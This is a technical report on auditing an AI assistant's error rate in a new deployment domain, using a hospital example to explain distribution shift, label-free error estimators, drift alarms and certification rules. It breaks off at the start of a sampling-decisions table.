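# Auditing an AI system in a new deployment domain from small labelled samples

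## What a benchmark score leaves unknown about a new domain

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with known answers. Developers run an AI system on the collection, count the wrong outputs and publish the result. This score measures the system's behaviour on the collection, but buyers often treat it as a guide to how the system will behave elsewhere. The system may behave differently in a particular hospital or call centre. The direct way to find out is a deployment audit, a procedure for assessing a system's reliability in the setting where it works, using data from that setting.

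Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer staff questions about its own procedures, such as how long to isolate a patient with a given infection, who may countersign a controlled-drug order, and which form goes with a night transfer. The assistant's published error rate on a benchmark is 4%. The hospital accepts at most 10% wrong answers and wants 95% confidence that the assistant stays within that limit. It has a log of 10,000 answers, and its experts have time to check a few hundred of them. The benchmark error is well below 10%, but it was measured on different questions, so it doesn't establish how often the assistant is wrong about the hospital's procedures.

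### The terms of an audit

A domain is a distribution of cases, meaning which kinds of case occur and how often. The source domain is the one that the benchmark, or any other earlier labelled data, came from. The target domain is the one that the system meets in the deployment under audit, which for the hospital means the questions its staff ask. The error rate in a domain is the probability that the system gives a wrong output on a case drawn at random from it. In this report, θ is the error rate in the target domain and α is the tolerance, the highest error rate the deployer accepts. The hospital needs to know whether θ ≤ α, with α = 0.10, but the published 4% estimates the error rate in the source domain.

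The auditor has to specify which population the target domain covers, because next winter's questions are a different population from the 10,000 logged answers. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (2026), which deals with classifiers in particle physics, defines its target metric on a population specified for each environment, not on "an unspecified future superpopulation". It also frames the claim under test as a tolerated drop from an archived source figure, which for the hospital would be a drop of six points from the benchmark score. Either form works if the auditor fixes it before looking at any labels. If the auditor changes the reference afterwards, the guarantee does not cover the new claim.

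An audit label is a trusted judgement, made for the audit, of whether one output was right. It matters who makes that judgement. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians with ChatGPT on questions about drug therapy, evaluators at three levels of experience checked the same 70 chatbot answers. The share judged to contain factual errors was 45.7% at the beginner level, 32.9% at the advanced level and 55.7% at the expert level. Agreement on what counted as a factual error, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was only 0.486. The choice of grader could therefore change a measured error rate by 23 points, more than twice the hospital's tolerance.

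Careful preparation can narrow that gap. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a real system in a Japanese university hospital that is similar to the invented one. Its developers gave each test question a reference answer, a set of accepted variants and the location of the supporting text, and checked the reference answers against the original documents.

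A certificate is a statement that a system's true error rate θ is at most the tolerance α. Certifying a system when θ > α is a false acceptance, and the certification rule must satisfy P(the rule certifies) ≤ δ for every such system. The hospital's 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. This describes how the rule behaves over repeated random samples, and it does not mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being good. A rule that never certifies anything avoids false acceptances but is useless, so the hospital also wants high power, which here is the probability of certifying an assistant that is good enough.

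An error rate measures only part of reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of failure. A 10% error tolerance counts a misnamed form and a wrong dose equally. The comment also says that 90% accuracy may suit a tool whose user stays in the loop but be inadequate for one that acts alone. The hospital's 10% tolerance therefore depends on staff looking at the procedure before they act on the answer.

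### How a target domain can differ

If the source and target distributions were the same, the benchmark error would match the target error, apart from sampling noise. Statisticians classify differences between the distributions by what changes and what stays fixed. In the definitions below, the input is a question and the label is its correct answer.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input does not. Suppose the assistant gets 22% of dosing questions wrong and 2% of all others, and dosing questions make up a tenth of the benchmark. Its benchmark error is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%. In a hospital where half the questions concern dosing, its error is 0.5 × 22% + 0.5 × 2% = 12%, which exceeds the tolerance even though its error rate on each kind of question is unchanged. Phrasing is also part of the input, and changing it can change the answers.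 *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on current Australian clinical policy, reports that ten models answered paraphrased questions consistently between 67% and 93% of the time. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from just 15 items and from scripts outside the benchmark's own harness.

Under label shift, the labels change in frequency, but the inputs typical of each label stay the same. Here the correct answers are of two kinds, those the manual supplies and "the manual does not cover this, ask your supervisor". Suppose the assistant errs on 3% of the covered questions and 23% of the uncovered ones, where it tends to invent a rule. If 5% of the benchmark questions are uncovered, the error is again 4%. At a hospital whose manual has many gaps, 40% of the questions might be uncovered. They look just like the uncovered questions in the benchmark, but there are more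 of them, so the error rises to 11%.

Conditional shift changes the probability of each label given the input. For example, if the hospital shortens an isolation period from seven days to five, staff may ask the same questions, in the same words and equally often, but a previously correct answer is now wrong. Because the questions are unchanged, no number of unlabelled questions can reveal the shift. The LLENS developers froze the version of their document collection before running the model, so the reference answers are valid only for that version.

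Conditional shift, such as a changed rule, is a reason to check a model's performance but a poor basis for predicting it. *AusClinBench* contains items for which the easiest answer to find online is a superseded or foreign rule, and its makers predicted in their build plan that web search would hurt models on them. In a July 2026 run, which they have not repeated, live search instead raised every model's accuracy, to between 84% and 95%, and accuracy also improved on those items.

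### Three claims behind one percentage

The claim "the assistant is 96% accurate" can refer to the items in the benchmark, the wider population of questions those items represent, or the questions in this hospital.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is performance on "all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark". The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider than the one for benchmark accuracy because it must allow for which items the benchmark's makers happened to select, as NIST's *New Report* explains. Two models can therefore differ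 significantly on the benchmark but not in generalized accuracy.

If the assistant got 20 of the benchmark's 500 items wrong, its error rate on those items is 4%. As an estimate for the wider population of questions, that figure has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or about 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 5.7%. A benchmark a hundred times larger would shrink the margin of error from 1.7 points to 0.2. Keller and colleagues, who evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, get narrower intervals by using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, though this requires extra assumptions. Both methods make the answer to the second claim more precise. Neither helps with the third, which depends on whether this hospital's questions are "similar" to those in the benchmark.

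*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses the term *content validity* for whether an evaluation covers all relevant cases. Evaluations often do not. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a widely used collection of scanned documents, all from one industry, one medium and one era, and concludes that accuracy on them is not evidence about documents from other settings. Scores are hard to interpret even within that benchmark, because the choice of software that converts the scans to text moves accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive generations of one model family differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points.

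### When benchmark evidence does settle the decision

In principle, a benchmark could still establish the third claim, and *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact condition. Let E(s) be the benchmark evidence about a system s, and let D(s) be the right deployment decision for it. A fibre is the group of all systems with identical evidence. The evidence determines the decision exactly when every fibre is pure, meaning that the same decision is right for all the systems in it. Equivalently, some function φ satisfies D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every admissible system.

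If D is a function of E, two systems with the same evidence must get the same decision. Conversely, if every fibre is pure, we can define φ on each fibre as the decision its members share.

Suppose two assistants have the same benchmark results E, including a 4% error rate, but one errs on 6% of the hospital's questions and the other on 14%. The hospital should accept the first and refuse the second, but any rule that uses only E will treat them the same way and get one of them wrong. A calibration summary or uncertainty score computed from E alone doesn't help, because it is also the same for both assistants. Only new information can distinguish them, either another measurement or a justified assumption about which systems are possible.

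Mansouri and Arai built a synthetic space in which the benchmark measures some directions of a candidate's behaviour and deployment depends on a direction partly outside them. They used conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled cases to set the width of an interval so that it contains the true value at a chosen rate, in this case 95%. When they calibrated the intervals on benchmark labels, coverage (how often the intervals contained the true value) was 94.98% for the quantity the benchmark measured and 10.07% for the deployment quantity. When they calibrated on deployment labels instead, coverage of the deployment quantity was 94.42%.

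Perfect benchmark results would not have closed the gap. Their bound on the deployment error of a candidate is

|Y − ŷ| ≤ e + R·g,

where Y is the true deployment response, ŷ the prediction from benchmark evidence, e the error on the benchmark quantity, g the size of the part of the deployment response that the benchmark cannot register, and R the distance by which candidates with the same evidence may differ in that direction. Setting e to zero leaves R·g. In the simulation, with e at zero, the rule could certify every candidate when g was 0, but only 69.9% of them when g was 0.5 and 45.4% when it reached 1.

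The authors designed that geometry, so the figures show that the failure can be severe, but not how common it is. Their real data come mostly from chemistry and materials science and include no language models. In JARVIS, a collection of materials data, they used predicted formation energy as the benchmark evidence and asked whether a material's band gap exceeds a threshold. Deciding from the benchmark evidence alone produced false decisions on 20.3% of candidates. A cautious rule that decided only the clear cases and measured the band gap in the rest cut this to 0.128%. But only 2.46% of cases counted as clear under that rule, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the band gap directly.

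The purity condition is also stricter than most deployers need, because a single exception makes a fibre mixed. In Tox21, a set of toxicity tests on chemical compounds, 97.9% of fibres were mixed, yet following the majority in each fibre gave false decisions on only 1.19% of held-out compounds. A deployer with a 10% tolerance can accept many mixed fibres, so Mansouri and Arai offer a version of the condition that weighs losses instead of counting exceptions. The deployer cannot find out from the benchmark evidence, however, whether its own case resembles Tox21 or JARVIS.

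### Confidence scores do not travel well either

Besides benchmark results, deployers commonly carry over a confidence score fitted on earlier labelled data, planning to send the least confident answers to a human. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested one such score on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved mathematics problems and then judged its own solutions. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled answers, used the model's internal activations during the judging to predict whether the solution was correct.

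They measured ranking quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, Gulati and Wunder's probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors on the dataset it was trained on than the model's own stated yes-or-no confidence did. They then trained the probe on one of two datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) or MATH (competition problems), and applied it to the other. In all six combinations of model and direction, its AUROC was lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset, by 0.040 to 0.270. The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, where the probe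 trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.865 for the one trained on MATH. In five of the six combinations, the model's own confidence, which needs no training data, ranked answers better than the transferred probe.

Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that their GSM8K and MATH runs also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and in the maximum length of a reply, so the experiment does not show that the dataset caused the loss. This confound makes the drop harder to explain, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to reuse a fitted score, because a real deployment also tends to change several things at once. In the same runs, and with the same caveat, all three models made roughly three times as many errors on MATH as on GSM8K, with Llama's error rate rising from 17.8% to 49.4%. A buyer might well have thought the two datasets similar, since both are mathematics.

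A stable AUROC does not by itself show that a classifier will work in a new domain. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a fake-news classifier that kept an AUROC of 0.987 on topics absent from its training data, even though about 30% of the articles it flagged as fake were genuine. The classifier still ranked articles well, but its cut-off no longer suited the new topics. Validation data from the original pool did not reveal this problem.

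### One model, two deployments

A model's score may also not transfer even if the questions are identical, because the hospital will deploy the model with a prompt, a document search and a screen in front of it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding around it and C the context of use. In their clinical example, one deployment passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. Another makes the same model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies, and withhold a recommendation until it has them. The two deployments behave differently with the same weights, so a test of the model alone cannot distinguish them.

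The argument is logically hard to fault, and it applies to error rates as much as to alignment, the paper's subject. How much it matters in practice depends on what the benchmark's users tested. If the vendor measured the 4% without the hospital's document search, the figure describes a different system. Rerunning the benchmark on the complete system would settle S but leave C open.

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined whether existing benchmarks fill the gap. They had two trained outside coders score ten alignment benchmarks, plus one control that tests automatic judges, on eight features of interaction. None of the eleven measured whether an output helps its user verify it, and only one gave even partial credit for the user's control over how the model works.

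Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the way they were selected may have produced the result. The authors respond to this objection by adding five well-known evaluations, including HELM and MMLU-Pro. All five score zero on both features, which makes 16 out of 16 without any measure of verification support. The additions address sample size better than selection, because most of them score responses to fixed inputs, where one would expect zeros. And a system may still do well on a property that no benchmark measures. The authors' experiment with 180 transcripts provides stronger evidence. A prompt asking for verification support raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2 but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, so an evaluator who predicted the effect on one model from the effect on the other would have been wrong.

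### What "automatic" can refer to

The hospital needs a rule for issuing or refusing a certificate, given 10,000 logged answers, a tolerance of 0.10, a δ of 0.05 and a few hundred audit labels. It also needs to know how much of the work can be automatic, which has no single answer because "automatic" could mean automating the sampling, the labelling, the calculation or the decision.

Software can draw a random sample from the log once somebody has decided which log represents the target domain. Labelling is harder to automate. An automatic judge, a model that grades outputs in place of a human expert, can mark all 10,000 answers overnight, but it is also an AI system working in a new domain, so the hospital has no more reason to trust its accuracy than the assistant's. If the auditor fixed the rule beforehand, a program can do the calculation, apply the rule and print the certificate. Somebody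 at the hospital still has to set the tolerance by deciding that one wrong answer in ten is acceptable, and take responsibility for that decision if the certificate turns out to be a false acceptance.

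## What can be inferred without labels from the new domain

A program could estimate the error rate without any expert time, using the hospital's 10,000 logged questions, the assistant's answers and confidence scores, and the labelled benchmark results. Researchers have built many such programs, and on standard test collections some come within a few percentage points of the true error rate. None can support a certificate on its own, because many different error rates are compatible with the same log.

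### Two hospitals with the same log

Staff at two hospitals might ask an assistant the same questions, in the same words and equally often, and get the same answers with the same confidence scores. The share of wrong answers could still be 5% at hospital A and 15% at hospital B, because hospital B has rewritten several of its rules and the assistant still works from the old manual.

Let p be the probability that a given certification rule passes the assistant at hospital B. The rule may use the log, the benchmark and random numbers, all of which have the same distribution at both hospitals, so p is also the probability that the rule passes the assistant at hospital A. With a tolerance of 10%, passing the assistant at B is a false acceptance, so p can be at most 0.05, and the rule's power to certify the good assistant at A is also at most 0.05. No rule can therefore do better than one that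 ignores the log and certifies 5% of applicants at random.

A longer log doesn't help, because the argument holds even for an auditor who knows the distribution of questions exactly. The argument wouldn't apply to a program that also read hospital B's new manual and compared it with the answers, but only because the manual contains information about which answers are right. Such a program is an automatic judge, which would itself need checking.

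*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result for classifiers, systems that choose a label from a fixed list. Suppose the auditor knows the exact joint distribution of inputs x and correct labels y in the source domain, p_s(x, y), and the exact distribution of inputs in the target domain, p_t(x). Without further assumptions, these determine a classifier's accuracy in the target domain if and only if they determine p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given the input in that domain.

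If the evidence fixes p_t(y|x), a classifier's accuracy can be calculated. For the converse, suppose two different candidates q and q′ for p_t(y|x) both fit the evidence. The classifier that outputs the label with the largest q(y|x) − q′(y|x) for each input is more accurate if q is true than if q′ is, so the evidence doesn't fix its accuracy. An auditor who could deduce every classifier's accuracy would therefore know enough to build the best possible one. The proposition leaves open whether an assumption about how one particular model errs could be enough to determine that model's accuracy, and most practical estimators depend on such an assumption.

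The same limit applies to confidence scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study whether an adjustment fitted in one domain keeps the scores that automatic judges give to answers calibrated in another. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Suppose all cases in the new domain look the same, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are right. Without labels from that domain, a procedure has to output the same probability q in both situations, so its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the first and |q − 3/4| in the second. At least one of these errors must be 1/4 or more, because the two frequencies are 1/2 apart.

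Even knowing the correct overall accuracy would not establish that the scores are usable. In another of Afrin and Shihab's examples, a judge scores half its cases 1/4 and half 3/4, and in the source domain these scores match the fractions of answers that are right. They still match in one target domain, but in a second the fractions are swapped, so the cases scored 1/4 are right three quarters of the time and those scored 3/4 only one quarter. Half the answers are right in all three domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target domain and 1/2 in the second.

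### Reweighting the benchmark

An audit without target labels therefore has to assume something about how the domains differ. Under covariate shift, the chance r(x) of a wrong answer to question x is the same in both domains. The target error rate is then

θ = Σ p_t(x) r(x) = Σ p_s(x) · [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] · r(x) = E_s[w(X) · L],

where the sums run over all questions, w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) is the importance weight of question x, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E_s is the average over the source domain. The auditor can estimate the last expression by multiplying each benchmark error by its weight and averaging.

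In the earlier example, dosing questions made up 10% of the benchmark and 50% of the hospital's questions. Each dosing item therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other item gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted error rate is 0.1 × 5 × 22% + 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% = 12%, which matches the hospital's true error rate.

The identity also requires overlap, meaning that every question that can occur in the target domain has a positive probability in the source domain. If a tenth of the hospital's questions concern a transfer form that the benchmark never mentions, no weighting of benchmark results can show how often the system gets those questions wrong, so the hospital's overall error rate could lie anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide.

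Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For a 500-item benchmark with the weights above, it is 500²/1,389, or about 180.

Auditors usually have to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish hospital questions from benchmark questions. If the training set holds equal numbers of both and c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the hospital, the weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Perfect separation is a bad sign because it indicates that the two sets don't overlap. Afrin and Shihab found almost no overlap between the everyday text tasks they compared, at least when they represented the text as word counts.

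For the hospital, the two conditions are hard to satisfy together. If x is only the text of the question, overlap is plausible, but r(x) changes because the correct answer to "how long do we isolate?" differs between institutions. Adding the relevant manual page to x gives each x the same correct answer everywhere, but it removes the overlap because the benchmark doesn't contain this hospital's manual pages.

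### Inferring the mix of labels

Under label shift, the auditor tries to estimate how common each label is. In the earlier example, the benchmark error was 3% on questions the manual covers and 23% on questions it doesn't. The auditor can't tell which of the hospital's questions the manual covers, but can count how often the assistant says that it doesn't cover a question.

Suppose the system gave this reply to 2% of covered questions and 77% of uncovered ones on the benchmark. If a share π of the hospital's questions is uncovered, the reply should make up a share 0.02(1 − π) + 0.77π of the log. If it makes up 32% of the log, then π = (0.32 − 0.02)/0.75 = 40%, and the estimated error rate is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 23% = 11%. With more than two labels, the auditor solves several such equations together by inverting the confusion matrix, which records how often the system outputs each label for each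 true label.

Dividing by 0.75 works because the assistant behaves very differently on the two kinds of question. If the two reply rates were only 0.05 apart, an error of one point in the observed share would move π by 20 points, and if they were equal, π could not be estimated from the log. The benchmark rates must also be estimated from enough cases. If 5% of 500 items were uncovered, the 77% and 23% figures would come from only 25 questions and have a standard error of about 8 points.

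The corrections for covariate shift and label shift can contradict each other on the same data, as Garg and colleagues show with a mixture of two bell curves. In a simpler version of their example, an assistant is always right on covered questions and always wrong on uncovered ones, which make up 4% of the benchmark. Questions about new equipment are 75% of the uncovered questions and 25% of the covered ones, so they are 27% of the benchmark, but they are 35% of the hospital's log.

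Under label shift, the rise must come from more uncovered questions, so 0.25 + 0.5π = 0.35, and the error rate is π = 20%. Under covariate shift, the chance that a question is uncovered stays at 11.1% for equipment questions and 1.4% for all others, so the error rate is 0.35 × 11.1% + 0.65 × 1.4% = 4.8%. The hospital should refuse the assistant under label shift and accept it under covariate shift, but it can't tell from the log which shift has occurred.

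*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) uses a weaker assumption that covers more kinds of change. The labels and a few input features may change together, as when customer losses rise in some states and fall in others, but the remaining features must keep their distribution given the label and the shifted features. Unlabelled data can then determine the new domain's distribution of features and labels, provided that the remaining features differ enough between labels and few enough features shifted. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But the auditor still has to assume that most features behave as before, and can't confirm this from the log alone.

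### Agreement among independent checkers

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that the input divides into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. How often predictions from the three views agree then gives information about how accurate each view's predictions are, an idea they trace to Dawid and Skene (1979). The method does not require the domains to resemble each other.

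A simple case shows how this works. Three checking programs mark each of the assistant's answers right or wrong. Their accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the same for right and wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent. Checkers i and j agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so

P(agree) = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ).

With bᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, this becomes 2P(agree) − 1 = bᵢbⱼ. Suppose checkers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64 and a₁ = 90%. If checker 1 marks 22% of the answers wrong, then 0.22 = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which gives the auditor an error rate of θ = 15% without any labels.

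Steinhardt and Liang's theorem covers any number of labels and unequal error rates, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the size of the model. It can recover the labels only up to a renaming. Checkers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as those in the example, so the auditor has to assume the checkers do better than chance. The amount of data required grows without limit as the views become less informative about the label, and two views are not enough to identify the error exactly.

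Independence is much harder to defend. Three checkers trained on similar text may make the same mistake about isolation periods. Three identical programs would always agree, so the formula would give an accuracy of 100% however bad they were. Steinhardt and Liang partly remedy this by requiring the views to be independent only within finer categories, such as the different ways of writing the digit 4. But an auditor who suspects a common source of error has to know enough about it to define those categories.

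### Turning confidence into an error rate

Most practical estimators start from the system's confidence, which for a classifier is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. The simplest estimator uses the average confidence as its estimate of accuracy. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so this usually overestimates their accuracy.

Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for overconfidence by subtracting the amount found on the source data from the average confidence in the new domain. If the assistant has an average confidence of 97% on the benchmark and an accuracy of 96%, it is overconfident by one point. If its average confidence at the hospital is 90%, the method estimates an accuracy of 89% there, or an error rate of 11%. The estimate assumes that the assistant is equally overconfident in both places.

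Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts cases instead of averaging scores. The auditor chooses a threshold t so that the share of source cases with confidence below t equals the source error rate. The share of target cases below t is then the estimated target error rate. On a 500-item benchmark with 20 errors, t is just above the 20 lowest scores, so 4% of cases fall below it. If 1,500 of the hospital's 10,000 answers fall below t, the estimated error rate is 15%, and the hospital has good reason to doubt the assistant. Those 1,500 answers are not necessarily the wrong ones, because the method matches only the number of errors.

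Suppose the 15% estimate is correct, and the hospital then issues a new manual while the assistant keeps using the old one. Another 1,500 answers are now wrong, which doubles the true error rate to 30%. The questions, answers and scores haven't changed, so 1,500 answers still fall below t, the estimate is still 15%, and DoC is the same. If the estimate had been 6%, the same doubling would have moved the assistant from inside the tolerance to outside it, at 12%, without any sign in the log.

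Another way to estimate the error rate is to train the same model twice from different random starting points and count how often the two copies disagree on target inputs. If repeated training runs spread their outputs over the possible labels in the same proportions as the true labels, the disagreement rate will be about the same as the error rate. The method fails when both copies learn the same mistake. A hospital that buys a finished assistant usually can't use this method because it can't retrain the model.

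In their 2022 experiments, Garg and colleagues compared these estimators mainly on image and text classifiers. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large photo collection, the better of their two ATC versions missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for DoC and 6.2 for disagreement. On product reviews, it missed by 1.6 points and disagreement missed by 17.9.

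All the methods did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subgroups. In the hardest such test, ATC's estimate was off by 18.3 points, and the other methods' estimates were off by more than 29. The hospital's error tolerance is only six points above the benchmark error, and a new institution's procedures look more like an unfamiliar subgroup than a variation on the old photographs.

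### What newer comparisons found

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) retests the older estimators and introduces a new tool, MOVAL. Its premise is that a model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident about those classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single confidence correction for all classes can match the overall accuracy on source data while being wrong for each class, and the estimate then fails when the class mix changes. MOVAL therefore fits a separate correction or ATC threshold for each predicted class.

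Li and colleagues ran six tasks in 6,572 test settings. Three were classification tasks, and the other three required the model to outline organs or lesions in medical scans. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy on the classification tasks, in percentage points. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the source data.

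| Estimator | One correction for all classes | A correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

ATC was the best of the older methods, with less than half the error of DoC. An ensemble that averages several of the corrected estimators had an error of 3.09 points, against 4.86 for the best existing method in that comparison. Li and colleagues used different combinations for different tasks and metrics, and a new user would have to choose a combination without labels to check it.

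The three-point errors are averages over particular shifts, so a hospital with a six-point margin could still see errors that exceed it. Of the 197 shifts in the classification tests, 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs and seven were skin-image collections from other institutions, although the average weighted the three tasks equally. When the target data contained only the two rarest classes of one dataset, the estimates were off by 27.0 points with a single correction and 21.7 points with class-specific corrections. Estimates of the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, were off by 14.8 points in classification even with the ensemble.

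MOVAL's developers designed it for changes of scanner, protocol or site that leave the relation between input and output largely intact. They ask users to check that the labelling concept and the population haven't changed. For more severe shifts, they recommend using a small labelled sample from the target domain to test the estimate and, if necessary, recalibrate it.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns such estimates into a decision. The developer sets a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, which would be six points for the hospital. A small statistical model, trained on labelled source data, uses twelve signals, such as the highest confidence and the gap between the top two labels, to estimate the probability that each output is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over a source test set and over the unlabelled target cases. It returns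 "suitable" if a one-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that the target average is more than m below the source average, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The filter's limit on false acceptances applies to true accuracy only if the predicted probabilities are correct on average in both domains, or if the auditor knows how far off they are. Suppose they are correct on the benchmark but overstate accuracy at the hospital by five points. A true drop of six points would then look like a drop of one, so the auditor would have to reduce the margin from six points to one. Measuring the five-point error requires labels from the hospital. Pouget and colleagues state that they can offer no guarantee without this calibration condition, and suggest that the model's owner periodically collect a small labelled sample from a potential user.

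They tested the filter without any such correction on satellite images, cell images and online comments, with m set to zero and a nominal false-acceptance rate of 5%. On data from outside the source distribution, the observed rate was 1.8% for satellite images and 3.1% for cell images, though the second figure is uncertain by almost nine points either way. On satellite images, the filter never passed a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. That result comes from about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments. However, the experiments reuse 46 target samples with different splits of the source data and three training runs, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. They restrict the method to classification under covariate shift.

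### Alarms from disagreement

Some methods only try to detect that a model has become worse, without estimating its error. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M. It gives the model a final layer that represents a range of plausible classifiers instead of one. For a batch of inputs, D3M samples many classifiers from this range, measures how often each disagrees with the main model, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this on many batches of held-out source data to learn which rates are normal. In deployment, it raises an alarm when the rate for a new batch is higher than, say, 90% of the rates from the source batches.

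D3M relies on the idea that classifiers which all fit the source data will agree on familiar cases and disagree where that data doesn't settle the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three datasets where a shift had made the model worse, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on source data. With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the deterioration 69% of the time in heart-disease records, 74% in a re-collected set of small photographs, and 99% in tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of ten, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease rates varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points even with batches of 50.

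Older detectors that look for any change in the inputs often missed the subtle shift in the photographs. One, which compares the model's output distributions, detected it only 12% of the time with 50 cases, although it reached 87% on the tissue images. Detectron, a disagreement method from 2023, performed best in five of the nine combinations of dataset and batch size, and D3M in three. The newer D3M's advantage is mainly practical, because unlike Detectron it doesn't need the original training data or further training during deployment.

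Users would soon abandon a monitor that raised an alarm at every change in the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M for this problem using general internal medicine records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on admissions before 2018 and ran it on later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly, and both D3M and the competing methods detected the drop.

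The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct labels stays the same, so it does not cover cases where the hospital rewrites its manual. It also defines deterioration as any error rate above the one on the source data. A rise from 4% to 5% therefore counts as a failure, even though the hospital would accept it, while an assistant that had a 12% error rate from the start would pass if it stayed there.

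### Using the signals to direct an audit

These methods give the hospital an easy way to decide when to start labelling. An ATC estimate of 15%, or a disagreement rate well above normal, justifies asking the experts to look this week instead of next quarter. A false alarm would waste some expert time, but wrongly certifying the assistant could leave a bad one in use. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate that runs every week will still raise about five false alarms a year when nothing has changed.

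The same signals can help decide what the experts should check. The classifier that separates hospital questions from benchmark questions also identifies topics missing from the benchmark, for which the 4% error rate measured on the benchmark is least informative. Confidence and disagreement can be used to rank answers by how suspect they are. Li and colleagues use MOVAL's corrected scores this way to identify weak classes and doubtful regions of heart scans. Ranking requires less accuracy from the scores than estimation does, because even if the scores are all too high, they can still place most wrong answers near the top of the list.

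It still needs the scores to have some relation to the errors. That relation is uncertain for text assistants, because nearly all the tests above used classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Gulati and Wunder's probe also lost much of its ranking ability when they moved it to a second set of mathematics problems. The relation can fail completely after a rule change. The assistant will repeat the old seven-day isolation period as confidently as it did when that answer was right, so experts who check only the low-confidence answers are likely to miss the error.

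## Deciding what to sample and who labels it

The hospital can catch confident mistakes as well as hesitant ones by checking randomly chosen answers. If every answer in the log has the same chance of selection, the share of wrong answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the log, however much the hospital differs from the benchmark. Before an expert reads the first answer, the hospital should also write down what counts as one case, which answers belong in the log, what makes an answer wrong, who decides, and what result earns a certificate. The table gives one reasonable set of choices.

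| Decision | The hospital's choice | Assumption it secures | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One answer shown to a member of staff | The measured rate is the one the hospital wants to limit | Few answers are wrong, but many tasks still go wrong |
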